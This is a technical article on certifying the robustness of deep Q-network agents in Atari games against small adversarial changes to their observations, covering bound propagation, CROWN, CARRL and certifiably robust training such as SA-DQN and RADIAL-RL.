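# Robustness verification of deep reinforcement-learning agents on Atari games

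## What does it mean to certify an Atari agent?

Robustness verification is the attempt to prove how a neural network behaves when its input changes slightly. In deep reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error to earn reward, the question is whether a small change to what an agent observes can alter its choices or lower its score. Much of this research uses games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, because the input is an ordinary picture, there are few legal moves, and the game keeps score. In 2017, researchers showed that changes too faint for a person to notice could ruin how these networks play, and the search for proofs followed.

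### How the agent plays

Most of the work concerns the deep Q-network, or DQN. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) at DeepMind trained it on seven games, using the same network design and settings for each. It outscored earlier learning methods on six of the games and an expert human player on three. It learned only from the picture, changes in score, a signal that the game had ended and the list of legal moves.

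The console's picture measures 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours. Software turns it grey, shrinks it to 110 by 84 and crops out a square of 84 by 84 that roughly covers the playing area. One still picture does not show which way a ball is travelling, so the software stacks the last four frames. This stack is the observation, and it holds 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 numbers. The agent chooses an action on every fourth frame of the game and repeats it in between. (In Space Invaders Mnih and colleagues used every third frame, because skipping four made the blinking lasers invisible.)

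From the observation the network computes one number for each legal action, of which there are between 4 and 18 depending on the game. Each number is an action value, or Q-value: the network's estimate of the future reward that follows from taking that action now. The agent takes the action with the highest value. A rule that turns observations into actions is a policy, written π, and the policy of a DQN is

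π(s) = the action a with the largest Q(s, a).

Reward is the change in the game's score at one step, and an episode is one game from start to finish. The future reward in the definition is a discounted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ slightly below 1, so that later points count for less. Training pushes Q(s, a) towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest action value at the next observation. Mnih and colleagues also clipped the rewards during training, counting every gain as +1 and every loss as −1. Because of the discounting and clipping, an action value does not predict how many points the agent will score.

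Two networks are called "the original DQN". The 2013 version has a layer of 16 filters (small grids of weights that slide across the picture) of 8 by 8 pixels, a layer of 32 filters of 4 by 4, and a layer of 256 fully connected units. DeepMind published a larger version in *Nature* in 2015, with 32 filters of 8 by 8, 64 of 4 by 4, 64 of 3 by 3, and 512 fully connected units. Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022) mean the larger one when they refer to the original architecture in *Deep Binary Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Verification*. Both networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass a positive number on unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. The smaller network applies 9,248 ReLUs to each observation, and the larger applies 21,632. This difference matters for proofs because each ReLU is either on or off, and Lazarus and Kochenderfer point out that a proof about n units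 can require checking 2ⁿ combinations in the worst case.

### How large is a small change?

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalizes the standard model of tampering, in which an adversary changes what the agent observes but not the game itself. If a tampered frame in Pong shows the ball slightly to the right of its true position, the agent moves its paddle in response to the false position, while the ball continues from the true one. An adversary that altered the ball's speed would pose a different problem, which has its own literature.

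If s is the true observation and δ the change, or perturbation, the network receives s + δ. An adversary free to replace the screen with any picture at all could defeat any agent that relies on it, so every guarantee comes with a perturbation budget ε, the largest change that it covers. Three norms serve to measure the change:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single pixel;
- ℓ2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes;
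- ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes.

The same alteration can have very different sizes in the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms. An 84 by 84 frame has 7,056 pixels, each with a grey level from 0 to 255. Changing every pixel by one level has ℓ∞ size 1, ℓ2 size √7,056 = 84 and ℓ1 size 7,056.

| Change, in grey levels | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel of one frame by one level | 1 | 84 | 7,056 |
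| Every pixel of the four-frame stack by one level | 1 | 168 | 28,224 |
| One pixel from black to white | 255 | 255 | 255 |

Papers usually divide the grey levels by 255, so they run from 0 to 1. One level then becomes 1/255, or about 0.0039, which is the ℓ∞ budget that Zhang and colleagues used on four Atari games. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025), a study of training for larger certified budgets, applies the same division to its budgets for Freeway, Pong and Bank Heist. Lazarus and Kochenderfer chose an ℓ1 budget of 0.01 for Q*bert. This is far stricter than the ℓ∞ budget of 0.0039, even though the number is larger, because it allows a total change of 2.55 grey levels over the whole observation, while the ℓ∞ budget lets each of the 28,224 numbers change by a full level.

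A guarantee in one norm implies a guarantee in another, but a much weaker one. A proof that covers every change to one frame of ℓ2 size 84 also covers every change of ℓ∞ size 1, along with many larger changes, such as a single pixel that jumps by 84 levels. A proof for ℓ∞ size 1 yields an ℓ2 guarantee of only size 1.

### Why a failed attack is not a proof

One way to test an agent's robustness is to attack it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step, PGD computes which small change to the pixels would most favor a different action, moves the pixels in that direction, and brings the total change back within the budget if it exceeds it. An agent's empirical robustness is the game score it still achieves under such attacks.

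This evidence is weaker than it looks. If each of a frame's 7,056 pixels may rise by one level, fall by one level or stay the same, there are 3 to the power 7,056 possible frames, a number with 3,367 digits. A ten-step attack tries only ten of them. The search is sensible, but a different one may succeed where it fails, as has often happened in the neighbouring field of image classification. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites work there in which stronger attacks broke 13 published defences.

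Zhang and colleagues trained one of their Pong agents against PGD, and it kept a perfect 21 points under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 1/255. Yet they could not prove that any of its actions would stay the same under every perturbation within that budget. A damaging perturbation may or may not exist, since the attack did not find one and the verifier could not rule one out.

A certificate is a proof that a stated property holds for every perturbation within the budget, including those that nobody has tried. Lazarus and Kochenderfer give the general form as a proof that F(x) lies in Y for every x in X, where F is the network, X is a chosen set of inputs, and Y is a chosen set of acceptable outputs. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it can always determine whether the property holds.

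Exact solvers aim for both. They write the network as a system of constraints and search for a counterexample, an input image in X whose output falls outside Y. If the search exhausts all possibilities without finding one, the property holds. But the problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

Bound propagation takes less computation. It passes the whole range of allowed inputs through the network layer by layer to compute a guaranteed range for each output. In an invented example with two actions, if the value of "up" must lie between 4.0 and 5.0 and that of "down" between 2.5 and 3.8, the agent chooses "up" whatever the adversary does. If the range for "down" reaches 4.2, the two ranges overlap and the result is inconclusive. The ranges are wider than the values the network can actually produce, so there may be no single allowed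 input that makes the two values equal. The method is therefore sound but incomplete. Splitting the inputs into smaller regions and bounding each one separately tightens the ranges. Some tools become complete with exhaustive splitting, but the computation again grows exponentially in the worst case.

There are also statistical guarantees, which hold with a stated confidence, such as 99 percent. For Atari agents, these mainly come from adding random noise to the observations. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents a framework for certifying Q-learning agents in which the guarantee covers every perturbation within the budget. The confidence level accounts for the chance that the random samples behind the guarantee are misleading. Other probabilistic verifiers estimate how likely an input from the allowed region is to trigger an unsafe action. A low probability is reassuring about accidental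 noise, but much less so about an adversary, who will look for the rare inputs that still trigger one.

### What can be proved

The most modest property is that the agent's action at one observation does not change. Wu and colleagues write it as

π(s + δ) = π(s) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

For a DQN, an action certificate is a proof that the chosen action's value stays above every other action's value under every perturbation of the observation within a given budget. The largest budget for which the proof succeeds is the certified radius at that observation. Researchers often report the action certification rate, the share of decisions in an episode that have a certificate at a fixed budget.

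The formula does not test whether the action is good. A network that always chooses the same action satisfies it at every observation and for every budget, yet plays most games terribly. *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (Jarne Ornia, Romao et al., 2022) proves the general result. It measures robustness by the reward a policy loses when noise disturbs its observations, and shows that a constant policy loses none under any noise. The paper proposes training that first brings the policy within a chosen tolerance of the best achievable reward, then looks for the most robust policy within that tolerance.

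Playing well does not make an agent robust either. Zhang and colleagues construct a three-state game in which the best policy earns nothing once an adversary swaps the states it observes, while a random policy keeps its modest reward. An agent with a higher certification rate can also have a lower score. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, Oikarinen and colleagues compared an agent trained by Zhang's method with one of their own. The agent trained by Zhang's method had a certificate for every action and scored 30.0, while theirs had one for 99.8 percent of its actions and scored about 33.

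A value floor is a different kind of statement about a single decision, namely that Q(s + δ, a) ≥ c for every δ within the budget. During play, the agent sees a picture that someone may have altered. The true picture lies within the budget around it, so a lower bound over that whole region also holds for the true picture. The agent can then choose the action with the highest guaranteed value. The floor does not show that the network's estimates are right. It bounds a number the network computes, in units of discounted and usually clipped reward, and a network that badly overrates an action will have a high floor for it too.

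A score certificate is a lower bound on the average total reward of an episode that holds even if the adversary perturbs every observation, each time within the budget. The proof has to account for how the game unfolds, because a changed action leads to different frames, which give the adversary new options. With two possible actions at each of 100 decisions, there are about 10³⁰ courses of play. Oikarinen and colleagues also note that finding the worst perturbation at each step is NP-hard. Statistical methods get around these difficulties by deriving a bound from the results of many noisy episodes.

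Such a floor comes much closer to what a user cares about, though an average can hide a disastrous game. In Pong, *CAMP in the Odyssey* treats each run as a win or a loss, so the expected return is the win rate, and a floor of 0.9 would still allow one loss in ten. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) extends score floors to objectives that give bad outcomes more weight than an average does.

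Finally, one can try to prove that the agent obeys a rule of the game, such as never losing a life. Such a game-rule property marks some game states as unsafe and requires that play from any permitted start never reaches them. This differs from a score certificate, since an agent that hides in a corner may never lose a life and never score a point. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) treats ruling out safety violations and putting a lower bound on the worst total reward as separate goals. For Atari, the exhaustive checks of game-rule properties have used untampered screens, so they show only what the agent does when it observes the game correctly.

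### From one decision to a whole game

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) divides the field into step-wise and multi-step verification. Step-wise verification, which includes action certificates and value floors, examines one evaluation of the network over a region of inputs and ignores what happens next. Multi-step verification covers the interaction between the network and its environment over time, which score floors and game rules require. The survey's other main division is between formal and probabilistic guarantees.

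Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe over a long run, because errors accumulate. This is clearly true of a robot arm whose movements shift slightly under noise, but it isn't always true of Atari games, where actions are discrete. Suppose the game has no randomness and every observation in an untampered episode has an action certificate. Then the first action is the same under attack, so the second true observation is the same, and so on to the end. No errors accumulate, and the attacked agent gets the same score it would have got without the attack, whether good or bad.

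The weakness of this argument is that it needs every link of the chain. At a certification rate of 99.8 percent, an episode of 2,000 decisions still contains four at which the adversary may be able to force another action, and after the first of these the game can move to screens that nobody has checked. A theorem of Zhang and colleagues shows how abruptly the guarantee gives way. They bound the value that a policy can lose to the strongest adversary by α times the largest shift in action probabilities that an allowed perturbation causes in any state, where

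α = 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × the largest possible reward.

For a DQN, the shift is 0 if the action stays the same and 1 if it flips. If the action cannot flip in any state, the loss is zero. If it can flip in at least one, the bound on the loss is α, which is 19,802 for the common choice of γ = 0.99 and rewards clipped to 1. With these settings, the discounted reward of an entire game cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative and useful score certificates need other methods.

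Most available tools verify single decisions. Of the formal methods that Marzari and colleagues compare, only one is multi-step, and it comes from control theory. Their tests of step-wise robustness use an aircraft collision-avoidance system, an aircraft rejoining task and two simple control problems, CartPole and LunarLander, all with fully connected networks. A CartPole network receives four numbers per decision, while an Atari observation contains 28,224. They found no standard benchmark for multi-step verification.

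Atari agents are in one respect easier to verify than much of what the survey lists as unsolved. Policies with an internal memory are hard to verify because their behaviour depends on everything they have observed so far, and it is difficult to determine which memory states can arise. The standard DQN has no memory beyond its four stacked frames, so a step-wise verifier can account for its entire input. The remaining obstacles to verifying a single decision are the number of pixels and the size of the network.

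## How do bounds on action values protect a single decision?

Bound propagation computes lower bounds on action values, which can guide an agent's moves. How close these bounds are to the true minimum depends on the method. Interval bound propagation, the fastest method, tracks only the lowest and highest possible value of each number in the network. Linear methods such as CROWN also track how each number depends on the pixels, which takes longer but usually gives tighter bounds.

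### Intervals

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each interval by its centre μ and its radius r. A layer with weights W and biases b turns these into

new centre = Wμ + b, new radius = |W|r,

where |W| is W without its minus signs. The ReLU that follows acts on the two ends of the interval separately. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

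A toy network with one input and two actions shows what can go wrong. The agent observes x = 0.5 and the budget is 0.1, so the true x lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The network computes

h₁ = max(0, 2x − 0.9), h₂ = max(0, 1 − x),

value of A = h₁ + h₂, value of B = 0.5.

The value of 2x − 0.9 has centre 0.1 and radius 0.2, so it ranges from −0.1 to 0.3. The ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so h₁ ranges from 0 to 0.3. The range for h₂ is 0.4 to 0.6, and adding the two gives A a range of 0.4 to 0.9. B's value of 0.5 falls inside that range, so the intervals don't prove which action has the higher value.

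Yet A is better for every allowed x. Up to x = 0.45, h₁ is zero and A equals 1 − x, which falls from 0.6 to 0.55. Above 0.45, A equals (2x − 0.9) + (1 − x) = x + 0.1, which rises from 0.55 to 0.7. The true range is therefore 0.55 to 0.7. The interval floor of 0.4 is lower because it adds the lowest values of h₁ and h₂, which no single x can produce together, since the first requires x to be at most 0.45 and the second requires x to be 0.6.

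Splitting the input range at 0.45 lets intervals settle the lower piece, where they give A's exact range, 0.55 to 0.6. On the upper piece, they still add 0 and 0.4 to get a lower bound of 0.4. But h₁ is always on there, so a method that keeps x in the formula finds A = x + 0.1, which is never below 0.55. A therefore exceeds B on both pieces, which completes the proof. Exact solvers repeat such splits until they have settled every case.

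Intervals lose information in the same way when we use them to compare two actions. Suppose one action is worth h + 1 and another h, with h anywhere between 0 and 2. Their ranges, [1, 3] and [0, 2], overlap, although the first action is always better by exactly 1. Gowal and colleagues avoid this loss in the last layer by bounding the difference between two outputs directly. Even so, they find that interval bounds are often loose on networks that weren't trained to keep them tight.

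### Keeping the dependence on the input

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN. (Huan Zhang, its first author, also led the 2020 work on tampered observations.) The method begins by finding a range, from l to u, for the input z of each ReLU. If l is at least zero, the unit is always on and passes z through unchanged. If u is at most zero, it is always off. Only the undecided units, whose range straddles zero, need an approximation, and CROWN traps their output between two straight lines:

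a·z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope a from 0 to 1.

It then works backwards from an action value. To find a floor, it replaces each unit in the last hidden layer with its lower line if the unit's weight is positive and its upper line if the weight is negative. It collects the terms and does the same for the layer before, until it has a formula in the pixels alone, w·s + c. The lowest value of that formula within a budget ε around the observation s is

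w·s + c − ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 for a budget in the ℓp norm.

For an ℓ∞ budget, ‖w‖_q is the sum of the absolute weights on all 28,224 numbers in an Atari observation. For an ℓ1 budget, it is only the largest absolute weight, so the same ε widens the bounds much less.

In the toy network h₂ is always on, and h₁ is undecided with l = −0.1 and u = 0.3. Fast-Lin, an earlier method that CROWN generalizes, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, u/(u − l) = 0.75. This yields

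A ≥ 0.75(2x − 0.9) + (1 − x) = 0.5x + 0.325,

which is lowest at x = 0.4, where it equals 0.525. That is above 0.5, so A wins without any splitting. The upper line gives a ceiling of 0.7, which is exact.

The slope a affects how tight the bound is. CROWN's adaptive rule sets a to 1 when u is at least as large as |l|, and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU. Here the rule gives a = 1 and the bound A ≥ x + 0.1, whose lowest value is 0.5, a tie with B. A slope of 0.5 would have cancelled x and given the true minimum, 0.55. The adaptive rule does better on realistic networks. On two large image classifiers, it proved budgets 19 to 26 percent larger than Fast-Lin did.

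CROWN's running time grows as m²n³ for m layers of n units. On one processor core, it took under four seconds per image for a network with four layers of 1,024 units, and 49 to 72 seconds for one with six layers of 2,048. The second network is between the two DQN designs in size. These times include a search for the largest budget at which CROWN can prove robustness, so a single check at a fixed budget is faster.

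### An agent that plays by the floors

A game agent has to move even when it is unclear which action is best, whereas a verifier for an image classifier can just warn that the label is uncertain. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) introduced CARRL, a rule that uses Fast-Lin's bounds to choose the agent's move. A longer paper, *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020), added further guarantees and an Atari test.

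CARRL works with a DQN that has already been trained. At each decision it computes a floor Q_l(s, a) for every action a, valid for all observations within the budget around the received one, s. It then plays

a_CARRL = the action a with the largest Q_l(s, a).

The move comes with a certificate of its quality. If s₀ is the true observation and Q_u is the ceiling, then

Q(s₀, best action) − Q(s₀, a_CARRL) ≤ (largest Q_u(s, a) over all actions) − Q_l(s, a_CARRL).

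Since the true frame s₀ lies within the perturbation budget around the observed frame s, no action is worth more at s₀ than the largest upper bound, and the chosen action is worth at least its lower bound. The agent therefore gives up at most the difference between these two bounds, which it can calculate without knowing s₀.

With linear bounds on the toy network, CARRL compares lower bounds of 0.525 for A and 0.5 for B, and chooses A. Its certificate is 0.7 − 0.525 = 0.175, although the real shortfall is zero, because the formula subtracts A's lower bound from A's upper bound. With interval bounds, A's lower bound is 0.4 and CARRL chooses B, which is the worse action for every possible x. A loose bound is therefore more harmful here than in plain verification, where it only leaves the property undecided.

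Everett and colleagues prove that an agent using exact minima never plays an action worth q or less at some possible observation if another action is worth more than q at all of them. CARRL has the same property when its lower bounds rank the actions as the exact minima would, for instance when no ReLU is undecided. CARRL does not provide an action certificate, because the adversary can still send a different observation that changes the lower bounds and the chosen action.

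On a desktop processor, a decision in the pole-balancing task CartPole took 0.68 milliseconds with bounds and 0.24 without. In a simulation of a robot avoiding a pedestrian, it took 1.85 milliseconds with bounds and 0.30 without. Both networks were tiny, with two layers of 4 units for CartPole and two layers of 64 for the pedestrian task. An Atari agent that decides on every fourth frame, at 60 frames a second, has about 67 milliseconds per move. Everett and colleagues expect CARRL to run in real time on larger tasks, citing evidence that Fast-Lin's running time grows linearly with network size and that graphics processors speed it up. Their Atari experiment did not test this because it did not use bound propagation.

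### Pong with a displaced ball

For that experiment, they trained the larger 2015 DQN on the standard version of Pong. The agent has six actions, four of which do nothing. At each decision, the adversary takes the last four full-size frames, finds the ball by its brightness and moves it down by a distance set for each test, from 0 to 7 pixels, keeping it within the playing area. An undefended agent places its paddle too low and misses.

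The defence builds k + 1 candidates for the true observation by moving the ball up by each whole number of pixels from 0 to k, where k is set by the defence. It shrinks each candidate to the usual 84 by 84 pixels and runs the network on all of them in parallel. For each action it takes the lowest of the k + 1 values, and it plays the action whose lowest value is highest. If k is at least the distance the adversary moved the ball, the true observation is among the candidates, so each action's lowest value is a valid lower bound without any approximation. The sensible response is to put the paddle in the middle of the possible ball positions.

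Everett and colleagues ran 50 games with various combinations of the two distances. The final score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, so it lies between −21 and 21. They plot the average scores as curves but don't list them. With no defence, the average falls as the displacement grows from 0 to 7 pixels. For each displacement, a larger defensive budget raises the average until the budget roughly matches the displacement, and then lowers it.

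This shows that choosing the action with the best worst case can help a full-sized Atari network, but it is weak evidence about certification in the usual sense. A budget of 7 pixels covers eight pictures per decision, all showing the ball at or above its observed position, so the guarantee would not cover an adversary that moved the ball up. The adversary was also predictable, so a program that knew the distance could have moved the ball back. This budget also does not translate into the norms used elsewhere. Moving a bright ball changes a few pixels by far more than an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 allows, while a faint change to every pixel fits within that ℓ∞ budget but is not among the eight pictures.

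CARRL used bound propagation itself in the two smaller tasks, where it raised a CartPole agent's reward under attack from 105 back to the maximum of 200 and reduced the robot's collisions.

### Estimated value and reward earned

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) correctly object in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* that CARRL essentially guarantees only the network's approximation of an action value at each step, not the reward the agent goes on to earn. The later version of CARRL has the same limitation.

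One reason is that the network may be wrong. Everett and colleagues assume that training has reached the optimal action values, Q*, but acknowledge that in practice it will not do so exactly. They suggest allowing for an error of up to α, which lowers every lower bound and raises every upper bound by α. The agent's choice stays the same because all the lower bounds drop equally, but the certificate grows by 2α. They call guaranteed convergence a major open problem in deep learning, and without such a guarantee, no value of α is proven to cover the error.

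The other reason would remain even if the network were perfect. Q* is the reward the agent can expect if it plays optimally from the next step on and sees the game accurately, which it can't do when an adversary tampers with every frame. Zhang and colleagues built their three-state game to show how much the values with and without an adversary can differ.

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) proves that the divergence disappears under a consistency assumption, which is roughly that no allowed perturbation changes an observation into one with a different best action. Q* is then also the best value any policy can achieve against the strongest adversary. The assumption is plausible in Pong when each pixel may change by one grey level. It fails when the perturbation can move the ball, because the altered image is an ordinary Pong frame in which a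 different move may be correct.

If the certificate is at most δ at every decision the agent faces under attack, the agent's expected discounted reward is at most (δ + 2α)/(1 − γ) below the optimum, because the shortfalls add up, with later ones discounted. For γ = 0.99 this is 100(δ + 2α). A point in Pong counts as 1, so even with a perfect network (α = 0), δ would have to stay below 0.01 at every decision to guarantee a loss of less than one point. The toy network's 0.175 would allow a loss of 17.5.

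The certificate limits how far the chosen action can fall below the top-rated action, according to the ratings the network would give on the clean picture. This protection is useful because a common attack on a DQN steers it towards an action that it would rate poorly on the clean picture.

Other researchers use the same kind of bounds to estimate the reward an agent would earn under attack. Oikarinen and colleagues use overlapping ranges to list the actions an adversary might be able to force, then play out a game taking the lowest-rated one at each step. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) builds such a list into the recursion that defines action values. In theory this gives a lower bound on the reward under the worst attack, though a trained network again only approximates it. *CAMP in the Odyssey* instead derives its bound from the returns of sampled games, as Kumar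 and colleagues do.

### When caution costs more than the attack

Pong scores fell at large budgets because the rule for choosing a move considers the worst possible ball position, however unlikely it is. A larger budget adds positions that never occur, and the worst of them can determine the move. Loose bounds were not the cause, since the defence evaluated every candidate exactly.

Where CARRL relies on bound propagation, approximation makes this worse. The toy network shows the effect as the budget around x = 0.5 grows:

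| Budget | Interval floor for A | Fast-Lin floor for A | True lowest value of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.525 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.513 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.508 | 0.55 |

B is always worth 0.5. An agent that uses interval lower bounds switches from A to B once the budget exceeds about 0.033, although A remains better throughout. Fast-Lin's lower bound also falls below the true minimum, because the range of h₁'s input widens and the lower line falls further below zero, while a ReLU's output is never negative. In a deep network, the error from each layer widens the ranges in the next.

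Everett and colleagues observed the same effect in the robot simulation. At a large budget, the lowest value they could find for one action by sampling was 0.3, while the guaranteed lower bound was 0.16. The reward dropped sharply once the budget exceeded about 0.2, and at 2.0 the robot ran away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal. They also attribute the drop to very cautious moves taking the agent into situations unlike those it was trained on, where its action values are less reliable.

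A slower linear-programming method with tighter bounds chose the same action as Fast-Lin on more than 99 percent of steps for budgets below 0.1, but the two methods diverged at larger budgets. This is encouraging, but the network had only two hidden layers of 64 units, and only two of its inputs were uncertain. An Atari network has more layers over which errors can accumulate, and all 28,224 of its inputs may be uncertain.

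Everett and colleagues also describe a variant that penalizes actions whose values vary widely within the budget. With a heavy enough penalty, the agent chooses the action whose value is least sensitive to the input, regardless of performance. In the toy network, that action is B, whose value never changes.

The budget is therefore hard to choose. The guarantee requires it to be at least as large as the adversary's, which the agent may not know, and any excess makes the agent play more cautiously. For random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, Everett and colleagues suggest a budget of 2σ to cover the worst case with 95 percent confidence. That works for a single sensor reading, but if independent noise affects all 28,224 numbers in an Atari observation, about 1,300 of them will fall outside 2σ at any moment. Covering all of them with 95 percent confidence takes a budget of nearly 5σ.

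## Can agents be trained to be certifiable?

Bound propagation proves very little about an Atari agent trained in the ordinary way. When Zhang and colleagues checked standard DQNs on four games with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, no decision in any game had an action certificate. They responded by including the bounds in training, so that the bounds are tight for the finished network.

Training on tampered frames, a more obvious remedy, worked badly. An agent trained with half its frames under attack scored 10.1 in ordinary Pong, where a standard DQN scores a perfect 21, and it still lost every point under attack. In Freeway, the same training lowered the ordinary score from 34.0 to 25.4, and the score under attack stayed at zero.

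### A game with false observations

The theory behind the newer methods starts from the state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a game by its states, its actions, the reward R for each move, the discount γ and the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. An SA-MDP adds an adversary, a function ν that replaces the agent's observation of s with one from a set B(s). The agent chooses its action from ν(s), but the reward and the next state depend on the true s. For the Atari agents, B(s) contains every observation within 1/255 of s in the ℓ∞ norm.

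Against a fixed policy, finding the worst adversary is an ordinary decision problem in which the moves are false observations and the reward is whatever the agent loses. Zhang and colleagues prove that repeating the update

V(s) ← min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R + γV(s′)]

converges to the policy's value under that adversary. The update has to run over every state and every allowed observation, so it suits toy problems and not Atari.

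Finding the best policy is harder, and their three-state game shows why. The states form a ring, and in each one the agent can stay or move to the next. The agent gets a reward of 1 for staying in state 2 or 3 or for moving from state 1, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99 and an adversary that can make any state look like any other, the discounted rewards are as follows.

| Policy | Without an adversary, from states 1, 2, 3 | Under the worst adversary, from states 1, 2, 3 |
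|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary policy | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Coin flip | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always move | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 |

No deterministic policy matches or beats the coin flip from all three states, whereas in an ordinary decision process some deterministic policy is always among the best. No policy of any kind is best from every state either. To match the 100 that "always stay" earns from states 2 and 3, an agent has to stay whatever it observes, because the adversary would otherwise show it the observation that makes it move. But an agent that always stays earns nothing from state 1, where a coin flip earns 50. The proof covers only policies that react to the current observation, so it leaves open whether an agent that remembers earlier observations could do better.

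### A penalty for actions that can flip

With no best policy to aim for in general, Zhang and colleagues trained agents to keep the same action throughout B(s). Their method for DQNs, SA-DQN, adds a penalty to the usual training error. If a* is the action with the highest value at the clean observation s, the penalty is

max { max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }.

The term in square brackets is a rival action's lead over a* at a tampered observation. If its largest value is positive, the adversary can change the action. If it is negative, a* remains the top action everywhere in B(s). The penalty has a shape researchers call a hinge: it falls as a*'s margin grows, then goes flat once the margin reaches the small constant c, so training stops widening it.

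Computing the penalty means finding the worst observation in B(s), which is too hard to do exactly. One version of SA-DQN searches for it with PGD, the attack used for testing. PGD may miss the worst case, so this version tends to underestimate the penalty. The other version never underestimates the penalty because it uses a convex relaxation, which replaces each undecided ReLU with straight lines, as CROWN does. A relaxed value below zero is an action certificate.

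The agents trained for 6 million frames on each of four games and then played 50 episodes with and without a ten-step PGD attack at 1/255. These were the results in 2020:

| Game | Training | Ordinary score | Score under attack | Actions certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Standard DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | 0% |
| | SA-DQN, PGD | 21.0 | 21.0 | 0% |
| | SA-DQN, convex | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | Standard DQN | 34.0 | 0.0 | 0% |
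| | SA-DQN, PGD | 33.9 | 23.7 | 0% |
| | SA-DQN, convex | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| Bank Heist | Standard DQN | 1,308 | 56 | 0% |
| | SA-DQN, PGD | 1,245 | 1,006 | 0% |
| | SA-DQN, convex | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98.4% |
| Road Runner | Standard DQN | 45,534 | 0 | 0% |
| | SA-DQN, PGD | 34,032 | 20,402 | 0% |
| | SA-DQN, convex | 44,638 | 44,732 | 47.5% |

The two versions of SA-DQN use the same penalty but estimate it differently, and only the convex version produced agents with any certified actions. Training against an attack can make an agent hard to attack without making it easier to verify.

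In Pong and Freeway, every action in the recorded episodes had a certificate, so no adversary within the budget could have changed those scores. The result for Road Runner is less clear. The attack did no damage, even with 50 steps instead of 10, but more than half of the actions had no certificate.

These percentages describe the screens from the test episodes. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the common term "certified defense" for this kind of training because the training yields no certificate for an unchecked input. A game agent can at least run the check as it plays, since a certificate around the observation it receives also covers the true one.

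### Counting only the flips that matter

SA-DQN penalizes any possible change of action, even between two moves that are equally good. The method of Oikarinen and colleagues, RADIAL-RL, weights each possible change by how much worse the other action would be. It uses interval bounds to get a floor and a ceiling for every action value. The training loss is

κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (adversarial loss),

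where κ lies between 0 and 1. For a DQN that took action a, the adversarial loss adds up, over every other action y,

D(y) × max(0, ceiling of y − floor of a + D(y)/2), with D(y) = max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, y)).

Suppose the chosen action has a value of 5.0 and a lower bound of 4.0. A second action has a value of 4.8 and an upper bound of 5.7, so an adversary might be able to make the agent choose it. Its term in the loss is 0.2 × (5.7 − 4.0 + 0.1) = 0.36. A third action has a value of 2.0 and an upper bound of 3.0, so it can't overtake the chosen action. Its term is still larger, 3.0 × (3.0 − 4.0 + 1.5) = 1.5, because the loss penalizes any margin smaller than half the difference in value and multiplies the shortfall by that difference. Here the margin is 1.0 and would need to be 1.5. Training therefore puts the most weight on separating good actions from bad ones.

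Interval bounds also made the training faster. A complete run took 17 hours, compared with 35 for SA-DQN on the same hardware.

A certification rate doesn't distinguish harmless changes of action from disastrous ones, so Oikarinen and colleagues also report a greedy worst-case score, the total reward when the agent always takes the lowest-rated action an adversary might force. An action counts as one the adversary might force if the upper bound on its rating is at least as high as every action's lower bound. In Pong, the RADIAL agent had certificates for only 89.4 percent of its actions but a perfect greedy worst-case score of 21, probably because several of Pong's actions have the same effect.

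In Road Runner, SA-DQN scored 44,300 under PGD, but its greedy worst-case score was 0. RADIAL's agent scored 44,445 and 45,770 on the same two tests.

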